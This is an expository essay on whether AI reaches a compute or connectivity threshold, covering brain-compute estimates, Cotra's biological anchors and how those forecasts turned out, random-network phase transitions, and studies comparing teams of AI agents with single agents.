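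Moravec's method, another of the four, is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives it less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and existing programs may not do everything the retina does. Some recent models of retinal neurons suggest higher estimates than Moravec's.

Physics limits how much computing the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most that many operations a second. The remaining method, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, uses communication between neurons as evidence.

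Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These estimates cover only processing speed. A machine also needs enough memory and fast access to it. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strength of every synapse, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

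Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit on the computing power a mature human-level system would need, which would mean one gaming card could run it. He accepts much of Carlsmith's arithmetic but counts only one operation for each spike that crosses a synapse. He also thinks programmers would need much less computation if they ran the brain's algorithms directly instead of simulating its cells. Game console emulators show how large such savings can be. Reproducing every quirk of a 1990 console, whose own chip ran at about 3 megahertz, took a 3-gigahertz computer, but less exact emulators had run the same games well on 25-megahertz machines.

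There are good objections to a figure this low. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, but most possible connections in a brain don't exist, so a table of them would be mostly empty. A card that had to process the empty entries too might need 10¹⁷ operations per second. It would also have to fetch the strength of each synapse from memory. At one byte per synapse and one reading a second, that is 10¹⁴ bytes a second, a hundred times the card's memory bandwidth. Byrnes replies that the synapses are highly redundant, and that an adult brain may store only about ten gigabytes of distinct information, which the card could read a hundred times a second. Learning may require still more computation, because the chemistry that adjusts a synapse is much more complicated than the spike that crosses it.

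Brain-based estimates of computing power differ mainly because people are estimating different things. Simulating the brain's cells in detail takes far more computing than producing the same behaviour some other way, and nobody knows how much of the detail matters. It is also easier to argue that a given speed is enough than that it is the minimum needed, so these estimates are poorly suited to setting a necessary threshold.

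### Measuring the brain's communication

All these figures count arithmetic. *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, estimates the brain's communication performance instead. It uses a supercomputer benchmark measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The benchmark builds a huge random network of points joined by lines, called edges. Starting from one point, it follows the edges outwards until it has reached every point it can. This involves hardly any arithmetic, and the computer spends nearly all its time fetching data from memory or from other processors.

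A brain can't run the benchmark, but it is a network too, and a spike crossing a synapse is rather like a program following an edge. AI Impacts therefore multiplied the number of synapses by the average firing rate:

(1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 1.8×10¹³ to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS.

The best computer on the benchmark in November 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scored 2.3×10¹³, just above the bottom of the range. Japan's Fugaku reached about 10¹⁴ in 2021. By late 2025, a cluster of 8,192 Nvidia H100 chips held the record at 4.1×10¹⁴, about two thirds of the top of the range. The largest AI data centre has well over a hundred times as many chips, so somebody could probably pass the top of the range by running the benchmark on more chips.

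AI Impacts had reasons to think communication might be the tighter limit. The brain uses at least a tenth of its energy to send signals along nerve fibres, and evolution would presumably have cut this use if the signals were not worth the energy. In computers, the number of links must grow faster than the number of processors if every processor is to reach every other quickly. Spikes are also easier to count than "operations", since they carry nearly all the brain's long-distance messages. This makes AI Impacts' range of estimates much narrower than Carlsmith's, spanning a factor of about 36 rather than 10,000.

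The narrow range depends on treating a spike and an edge as equivalent. The timing of a spike may carry extra information, and the count leaves out communication inside a neuron. The networks also differ, since each point in the benchmark has 32 links on average and a neuron has several thousand. But the benchmark's links run at random across the whole machine, which is probably harder to handle than a brain's mostly local wiring.

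Supercomputers caught up with the brain in 2005 if measured by arithmetic, and in 2014 at the earliest if measured by communication. The dates differ because computers do more arithmetic relative to communication than brains do. Sequoia performed about 1.7×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or roughly 700 arithmetic operations for every edge it followed, while a brain does the equivalent of about one if Moravec was right. A conventional computer that matches the brain in communication therefore exceeds his arithmetic figure by a factor of several hundred.

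AI Impacts also expected the price of brain-level TEPS to fall below $100 an hour within about seven to thirteen years, or between 2022 and 2028. If each chip costs $2 to $3 an hour and cost falls in proportion to the share of the machine used, the record cluster could supply the low end of the brain's estimated range for roughly $700 to $1,100 an hour. Smaller machines may cost less per TEPS, but on this evidence prices have fallen much more slowly than AI Impacts expected.

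That hasn't obviously slowed AI. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large blocks of numbers that a chip can read in order, so they don't need a machine that is good at following random links. A program that worked more like a brain might need one.

### What AI could do when machines passed each level

| Level | Who proposed it | First machine to reach it | What AI could do then |
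|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations/s | Moravec; Byrnes's upper limit | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | A driverless car completed a 212-kilometre desert course |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | Roadrunner, 2008 | Phones took spoken web searches, with many mistakes |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | K computer, 2011 | IBM's Watson beat champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's main range | Summit, 2018 | One program, AlphaZero, could teach itself chess, Go and shogi |
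| 10²¹ | Carlsmith: under 10% chance that more is needed | Largest AI data centre, by May 2026 | Models completed software tasks that take people several hours |
| 1.8×10¹³ TEPS | AI Impacts, low end | Sequoia, 2014 | Programs wrote rough one-sentence captions for photographs |
| 10¹⁴ TEPS | AI Impacts, middle of the range | Fugaku, 2021 | GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but often contradicted itself |
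| 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS | AI Impacts, high end | None by late 2025 | – |

The supercomputer speeds in the table are for 64-bit numbers, while the data centre's is for less precise 8-bit numbers, so the dates are only rough. No row up to 2018 coincides with anything like general AI, so none of those speeds was enough by itself. Leading models have always run on hardware above Moravec's level, but nobody has shown that they need that much computing power.

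### The argument from chimpanzees

The best argument from biology for still expecting a threshold, after the levels passed without incident, is a comparison with our nearest relatives. A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, a little over three times the chimpanzee's 400 or so. The two species separated only six or seven million years ago, which left little time for new mechanisms to evolve, and by neuron counts the human brain looks much like an ordinary primate brain scaled up. Yet only humans have developed anything like telescopes or vaccines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among those who have taken this as evidence that a modest increase in computing can produce an enormous change in ability.

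Brain size can't be the whole explanation. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a person. An elephant's whole brain has about three times as many neurons as ours, though most are in the cerebellum. Neither animal has technology, whereas *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human from the Indonesian island of Flores, seems to have made stone tools with a brain about as big as a chimpanzee's. Brain volume also varies by a factor of nearly two among healthy people, but it only weakly predicts their test scores.

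A more convincing explanation is that our ancestors became able to teach each other well enough for knowledge to build up across generations. Each child could then start from what earlier people had worked out, which made larger brains and longer childhoods more worthwhile. A person who grew up alone in a forest would not invent a telescope. On this account, the threshold was in language and the copying of skills, and a population crossed it. Language models started out past this threshold because developers train them on what people have written.

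Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2018. He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving in forests rather than for doing science, so scientific ability could improve greatly and quickly once selection began to favour the traits it depends on. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can. They should therefore find the intermediate improvements that evolution skipped, and progress should look smoother.

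I think the evidence from language models favors this last point. Tripling both a model's size and its training text takes about nine times as much compute, and developers have made several increases of that size since GPT-3. Models improved a great deal each time, but no single increase produced a gap as sharp as the one between chimpanzees and people.

### From a brain's speed to the cost of training one

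The estimates so far also leave out the decades of learning a person needs before becoming an engineer. A machine that can run a trained model usually has far too little computing power to train it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the training compute in a long draft report of 2020, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, by which she meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer would be able to afford it. For the first part she used six comparisons with biology, the anchors. Epoch AI, in a visual guide to the report, gives these medians and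 weights:

| Anchor | What Cotra counted | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-speed network that needs 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
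| Genome | A brain-speed network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

The lifetime anchor is based on the number of operations a brain performs while it grows up. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ in that time. Cotra raised this estimate a great deal, arguing that engineered systems are usually less efficient than natural ones, and that AI projects were already using close to 10²⁴ operations, so someone should have succeeded if that were enough.

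For the horizon anchors, she assumed a network that performs about as many operations as a brain for each second of experience, and used the ratios typical of existing networks to work out how many parameters it would have. Empirical scaling laws then indicate how many lessons a network of that size needs. In outline,

training compute = (operations per second of experience) × (seconds per lesson) × (number of lessons).

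The middle term is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but each result might take years for one that learns to run companies by running them. Cotra named this as her largest source of uncertainty, and it alone spreads the estimates over five powers of ten.

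For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, and added up their computation since the first neurons appeared. The anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, a factor of ten trillion. They give a probability distribution over where the threshold might be, rather than a single value.

Cotra converted compute requirements into dates by assuming that hardware prices would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on one model would eventually level off at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. The result was an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100.

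### Objections to the anchors

Yudkowsky rejected this approach in his 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that a brain and an AI program use computation so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. He compared the approach to predicting that general AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, which is roughly the power the brain uses. He expected general AI sooner than Cotra did because he thought researchers would find new methods that made calculations based on those of 2020 irrelevant.

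Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was useful for setting bounds on the date but had never been able to pinpoint it. On his blog, Cold Takes, he noted points that hold even if many of Cotra's numbers are wrong. AI models would probably become comparable in size to a human brain for the first time within a decade or so. If models kept growing and improving at the rates in the report, even some of its most extreme levels of compute would probably become affordable this century.

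That is a fair defence of the upper end of the range. If 10³⁷ operations would be enough using a method we already know, a world that can run that many should have general AI unless something other than compute is missing. The defence is much weaker at the lower end, where Yudkowsky's objection applies fully, because a better method could always need less compute.

Cotra judged algorithms to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays David Schneider-Joseph's observation that she based this partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contain almost no information about the algorithms of 2020.

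### Davidson's range

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built on Cotra's work in 2023 but dropped the assumption that the transition happens at a single level of compute. In his model, AI can do a growing share of the economy's intellectual tasks as training compute rises. He measured the transition from the point where AI could readily do 20 percent of those tasks to the point where it could do all of them. His best guess was that reaching the second point takes about 10,000 times as much compute as reaching the first, counting better algorithms as extra compute.

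The speed of the transition then depends on how quickly developers cross the range. If compute and algorithms together improved 3.6-fold a year, roughly the pace that Cotra and Davidson expected, crossing it would take about seven years. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, because AI that does a fifth of the work also helps to design chips and improve algorithms, and people invest more as it earns more. The transition can therefore seem abrupt even though no particular amount of compute triggers it.

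### How the forecasts turned out

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecasts by Cotra and Davidson in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), drawing on a report card by John Crox that compared them with Epoch AI's data. The forecasts were close on spending and the price of computing but badly wrong about algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Together with longer training runs, this meant that effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

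A developer who needs a million times more effective compute gets it in about eleven years at the slower growth rate and in less than six at the faster one. Davidson's changes had moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, the median date moved to 2030.

Cotra had acknowledged that she spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a study of how much less compute was needed each year to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2020, and progress on easy targets turned out to be a poor predictor of progress on hard ones.

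Current models can be placed roughly on her scale. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to mid-2025, one operation in mid-2025 did the work of about 240 in 2020. Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP would then equal about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, which is above the lifetime anchor but nearly a thousand times below the short-horizon anchor. If this effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs would reach the short-horizon anchor around 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor around 2030. If general AI already exists, five of the six anchors were too high.

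Astral Codex Ten treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which is how much experience a model goes through for each piece of feedback in training, with the length of time a task takes a person, which is what the tests measure. Models trained mostly to predict the next word, with feedback at every step, can now complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that long tasks don't need long-horizon training, which uses more compute, and so it favours the lower anchors.

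Yudkowsky's shorter timeline now looks more accurate than Cotra's, though so far the reason he gave for it looks weaker. Alexander argues that no new paradigm has replaced large neural networks, and that progress came sooner mainly because the existing one improved faster than Cotra assumed. The reasoning models of 2024 are the closest to an exception. They let developers increase a model's ability by using more inference compute, which Cotra's calculation did not include.

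Cotra erred in the same direction as most recent AI forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress, up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and adding up to a year to their six-month predictions would have made them fairly accurate.

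Some of the misses were very large. Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

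Todd gives two reasons why he underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones. He also read test scores on the wrong scale. When progress is steady in proportional terms, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. However, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

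Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts about AI progress in 2025 and found that most of the median answers were close to the actual results. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. These respondents were predicting scores on existing tests a year ahead, which is much easier than what Cotra attempted. She had to estimate both how fast compute would grow and how much would be enough, and only the first estimate can be checked so far.

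## Whether connecting enough units produces intelligence

The brain-based estimates express the threshold as an amount of computation or, in the case of TEPS, communication. Some people have instead proposed a threshold in the number of connections. They suppose that many simple units do little while mostly separate, but start to act as a whole once enough links join them. Something like this provably happens in random networks, so the idea is more plausible than it may sound.

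### When a random network joins up

The biologist Stuart Kauffman popularized an illustration that starts with 10,000 buttons scattered on a floor. Someone repeatedly picks two at random and ties them together with thread. Early on, lifting one button brings up at most one or two others. After 5,000 threads, which have 10,000 ends, each button has one thread on average, and a large clump begins to form. By 10,000 threads, lifting a button will usually bring up most of the buttons on the floor.

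Mathematicians call the clump a giant component, and Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out how it behaves around 1960. Let *c* be the average number of links per unit and *S* the share of all units in the giant component. A unit is outside the giant component only if it has no link to any unit inside. On average a unit has *cS* links to units inside, and when links fall at random, the chance of having none is e^(−*cS*). The share outside is 1 − *S*, so

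*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*).

Zero always solves this equation. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) uses a graph to show when there is another solution. The right-hand side starts at zero, rises with a slope of *c*, then flattens. If *c* is 1 or less, the curve never gets above the straight line *y* = *S*, so zero is the only solution. If *c* is greater than 1, the curve rises above the line at first and crosses it later, and the crossing gives the size of the giant component.

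With *c* = 0.5 there is no giant component. With *c* = 1.5 the giant component contains about 58 percent of the units, since 1.5 × 0.583 is 0.874, and 1 − e^(−0.874) is 0.583 again. With *c* = 2 it contains about 80 percent. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* also gives a formula for the average size of the group containing a unit outside the giant component, 1/(1 − *c* + *cS*), where *S* is the fraction of units in the giant component.

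| Average links per unit (*c*) | Share in the giant component (*S*) | Average group size for the other units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 94% | 1.2 |

The giant component appears at an exact point and grows smoothly from there, which Mark Newman's review *The structure and function of complex networks* classes as a continuous phase transition. At *c* = 1.01, it holds only about 2 percent of the units. Even so, it differs greatly from the other groups, whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, according to *Introduction to graphs*. In a network of a million units with *c* = 2, the giant component has about 800,000 units and the next largest group has a few dozen.

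Most real networks are less random than this, because a few units, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. In these networks, a giant component exists if units have, on average, more neighbours two steps away than one step away. Hubs create many second neighbours, so a giant component can form with fewer links.

### Huberman and Hogg's prediction

In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, applied this mathematics to AI. They predicted that large AI systems would change suddenly from disjointed parts into coherent structures when their connectivity passed a critical value. Scaruffi, who doubts that faster computers alone produce a change in kind, thinks their approach is a better way to study very large computations.

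Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the simplest version of their model. It follows one event, such as a program applying a rule, and all the later events that result. If each event sets off *z* others on average, the expected total is

1 + *z* + *z*² + … = 1/(1 − *z*),

as long as *z* is less than 1. The total is 2 when *z* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and in a real system the chain may go on until it runs out of units or time.

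Alan Turing had made the same comparison long before. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) likened a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. If the pile is below a critical size, a neutron entering it causes a disturbance that dies away. In a larger pile, the disturbance can keep growing. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them prompts less than one idea in reply on average. He thought a few were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too, but he didn't suggest that building a bigger machine would do it. He thought the main problem was programming, and proposed teaching a simple machine the way people teach a child.

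Huberman and Hogg also applied their model to search, where passing the threshold does harm. Suppose a program has to find a path 100 steps long through a branching maze. Each junction has ten branches, only one of them right, and a rule of thumb lets the program skip most of the wrong ones. If the rule misses 9 percent of the wrong branches, *z* is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, and the program visits about 460 junctions. If the rule misses 11 percent, *z* is 1.1 and the program visits about 680,000, nearly 1,500 times as many. This is an abrupt change in an AI program, but more connectivity makes the program worse by giving it too many paths to explore.

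### The test on spreading activation

In *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks* (1987), Shrager, Hogg and Huberman tested the prediction on a type of program that psychologists used to model memory. Each unit stands for a concept, and activity spreads along the links between units, so activating "bread" also activates "butter". They made networks of 100 units with random links and fed a constant input into one unit. At each step, each unit lost a fraction γ of its activity and passed α times its activity to its neighbours.

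The first two experiments kept α at 0.6 and γ at 0.4 and raised the number of links from 20 to 100, or from an average of 0.4 links per unit to 2, with 25 trials at each setting. The share of active units rose gradually, because a network of 100 units is too small to show a sharp change. But the variation between trials, relative to the average result, peaked near 50 links, or one link per unit, which is where the theory predicts the transition. Physicists look for large fluctuations like these when a system is too small to show the transition directly.

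In the other two experiments, they fixed the number of links at 20 or 70 and gradually raised α while lowering γ. Total activity rose sharply when the two were equal. This is because, if the source has at least one link, each step multiplies the existing activity by 1 − γ + α and adds the new input. With α at 0.4 and γ at 0.6, the multiplier is 0.8 and total activity settles at five times the input. With the values reversed, the multiplier is 1.2 and activity grows until the experiment ends. In the network with few links, this growth stayed within a small cluster around the source.

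Shrager and colleagues showed that the number of links controls how far activity spreads, and that the balance of α and γ controls whether it dies down. Their networks had no task to perform, so the experiments couldn't show any improvement in performance. It is also unclear how well such theory applies to real machines. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Chover (1987) proved that transitions must exist in certain infinite models of brain tissue, but found that finite versions may not have them in the usual sense, though their short-term behaviour can still change markedly.

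Later AI researchers found sharp thresholds mostly in the problems they gave their programs. *Stochastic Search and Phase Transitions* (Selman, 1995) describes how the hardest puzzles cluster at a critical ratio of constraints to variables, about 4.3 in one standard kind of logic puzzle. Below that ratio a random puzzle nearly always has a solution, above it a puzzle almost never does, and near it programs struggle to tell whether a solution exists. The ratio is useful for choosing test problems, but its existence doesn't mean a program becomes intelligent at some threshold.

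### Networks that might wake up

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought a machine far more intelligent than any person would probably need to be "ultraparallel", doing an enormous number of things at once, even though he expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does. He suggested giving its artificial neurons short-range radios so that they could connect without wires. Good was largely right about parallelism, since AI chips perform thousands of operations at a time. But he considered it a requirement for such a machine, and didn't claim that enough parallel parts would become intelligent by themselves.

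In *The coming technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear within thirty years. One was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". He thought this depended largely on better hardware, but he gave no number of computers or links in that passage at which it would happen. Including the users also makes the claim easier to satisfy, because a network that includes people already contains a lot of human intelligence.

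In his 1982 book on the "global brain", the British writer Peter Russell suggested that a new level of organisation tends to emerge when about ten billion units join together. He pointed to the atoms in a simple living cell and the neurons in the human cortex, and noted that the world's population was approaching the same figure. Two or three rough matches are weak evidence, especially since Russell chose which units to count. The pilot whale is a counterexample, because its cortex has well over ten billion neurons. More than ten billion devices were also online by the early 2020s, and no mind has emerged from them.

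In the 1990s, Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, and Johan Bollen proposed a more careful version of the idea that connecting enough units produces intelligence. They suggested that the web should change its own links according to how people used them, strengthening popular routes and adding shortcuts, somewhat as a brain strengthens synapses. They tried this on a web of 150 common English nouns, and the links gradually came to reflect how readers associated the words. The improvement came from a learning rule and the readers' knowledge, and adding links at random would not have produced it.

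### What a giant component guarantees

A giant component guarantees that signals can get from one unit to another, but it doesn't determine what the signals are or what the units do with them. The equation for *S* also describes the spread of a virus, a rumour or a useful idea. In a simple epidemic model, *S* is the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, and *c* is the number of people each patient infects early on. When *c* is 2, *S* is about 80 percent.

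The threshold is also very low. Joining *n* units so that each can reach all the others takes at least *n* − 1 links. Each link counts toward two units, so the average is at least 2 − 2/*n* links per unit, which is more than 1 for any network of three or more. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had four computers and four links in December 1969, an average of two links per computer. Michalis, Petros and Christos Faloutsos studied a map of 4,389 of the networks that made up the internet in December 1998, which had an average of about 3.8 links each. If passing *c* = 1 were enough for general AI, general AI would have arrived decades ago.

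A defender could answer that the network also has to be large, that its links have to be fast, or that its units have to do the right kind of computation. None of these reasonable requirements follows from the mathematics of random networks, and the last covers most of what AI researchers work on. Without them, the claim is only that the parts of a system have to be able to reach one another before they can work together, which is a modest necessary condition.

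### Removing links from a trained network

There is good evidence that a working AI system can fail abruptly when it loses too many connections. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) trained two small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and, separately, handwritten Japanese characters. They deleted the weakest connections in 5,000 steps, retraining the networks after each step.

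The networks could lose up to 98 percent of their links with little effect. The simpler network, which began at 97 percent accuracy on digits and 86 percent on Japanese characters, collapsed in performance when about 1 percent of the links remained. Its accuracy dropped abruptly on digits, while on the harder Japanese characters it began falling earlier and more gradually, then collapsed sharply with about 1.2 percent of the links left. Around the same point, the networks began sorting the images into fewer and fewer of the ten possible classes.

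Pesce and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition controlled by connectivity. The result shows that a trained network needs some minimum set of links to keep performing its task, but not that adding links creates the ability, which the network had already acquired through training. Before training, a network with every link in place would score about 10 percent on ten classes, the same as guessing.

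In the same study, networks with as few links as the pruned ones, but with the links placed at random, could not be trained at all. When the links were shuffled but each unit kept the same number as in the pruned network, training worked, though less well than in the full network. All these sparse networks had the same number of links, so the difference in results came from how the links were arranged. The critical percentage also depends on the method, since performance falls much sooner without retraining after each cut.

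Brains lose connections as they develop. Peter Huttenlocher found in 1979 that the density of synapses in part of the human frontal cortex peaks at age one or two, about 50 percent above the adult level, and then declines until around sixteen. Children become far more capable during this decline.

### AI agents as the units

The connectivity idea has become more plausible again because the units can now be AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program, and use the results to decide what to do next. Each agent is already fairly capable, so a network of them might be more general than any single agent.

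In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind think that general AI may first appear as a group of agents with complementary skills, none of them general. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It assigns a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then writes the summary itself. They argue that such arrangements make economic sense because a top model costs too much for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

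Tomašev and colleagues suggest that collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how much they interact, provided there is enough compute. Shared standards for communication between agents and tools, such as the Model Context Protocol, make new links easy to add. In this account, general ability arrives later if linking agents stays difficult, because the network stays sparse. The network could become much denser very quickly if adding links took almost no effort.

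They leave open whether the transition would be gradual. Skills might slowly accumulate, or someone might introduce a much better orchestrator, the program that divides up tasks and assigns them. In the second case, the sudden change would come from better software running on a network that was already connected. There might also be no clear date for the transition. They propose looking for networks that routinely solve problems no single member can solve, across enough different fields, and for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. People could be part of such a network, for example by doing physical jobs the agents assign.

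*Distributional AGI Safety* offers a hypothesis but no experiment showing that denser networks are more general. Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) used the language of critical points to predict the opposite. In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, they simulated AI systems whose performance levelled off or became unstable once the systems were too complex. That result depends on the assumptions built into the simulation, and real models have improved enormously since, but it illustrates that crossing a critical point need not improve a system.

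### When adding agents helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program simply put their outputs together. In the second, a coordinator assigned work and checked it. In the third, the agents discussed the task as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with discussion. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same limit on total steps, so each team member got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

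| Task set | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% (coordinator) | +57% |
| Web research | +9% (discussion) | −35% (separate) |
| Office tasks | +6% (discussion) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% (separate) | −19% (coordinator) |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (separate) |

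These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the average success rate rose from 34.9 percent for a single agent to 63.1 percent for a team with a coordinator. One agent tended to follow a single line of research and run out of steps, while a team could look into regulation, news and company filings at the same time.

The *Minecraft* tasks suited a single agent because each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, an agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another and used up its budget on messages, although any of the agents could see both immediately.

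More communication did not reliably make a team perform better. Hybrid teams had the most overhead, at 515 percent, compared with 285 percent for teams with a coordinator and 263 percent for teams that used discussion. Yet they did slightly worse than either in financial analysis. But agents with no links to each other often did worst, partly because the program that collected their work didn't compare their answers or take a vote.

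Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This rule is rough, since single agents succeeded on 63 percent of the office tasks and teams that discussed the work still did slightly better. The full statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in scores, though it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87 percent of the combinations held back for testing. The software and command-line results each come from only 20 tasks.

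They also estimated how much extra work errors caused. By this measure, separate agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, and a coordinator cut that to 4.4-fold. These figures are a poor guide to how often teams fail, because teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

### Teams and single agents with equal compute

Many earlier studies reported that teams of models beat single models, but a team also does more computing. To find out how much of the gain comes from communication, researchers have to give the single model the same amount of computing. A simple way to use it is to have the model answer the same question several times, without seeing its earlier attempts, and take the most common answer.

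Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies that allow teams to be compared with a single model. When the single model could vote over several answers or had a matched budget, teams trailed it by 4.2 percentage points on average. The average favoured the single model in eight of the nine studies. Of 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten one answer from one model, 53 showed no team advantage once the single model could vote.

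In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, the gain from using several agents came from voting rather than communication. A single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time on average. A vote over five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7 percent of the time. After the agents debated, accuracy was only 71.5 percent, even though the debate used more compute.

A small model in *PACE* explains how discussion can do this. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents start out right, the round changes that share by

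(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*.

This is negative whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 20 percent and *b* is 10 percent, the break-even point is two thirds. Agents that are right half the time improve to 55 percent, while agents that are right 80 percent of the time fall to 76 percent. So discussion makes agents less accurate if they start above a threshold accuracy. This fits the general pattern Kim and colleagues found, though the model assumes that how easily agents are swayed doesn't depend on how many of the others are right.

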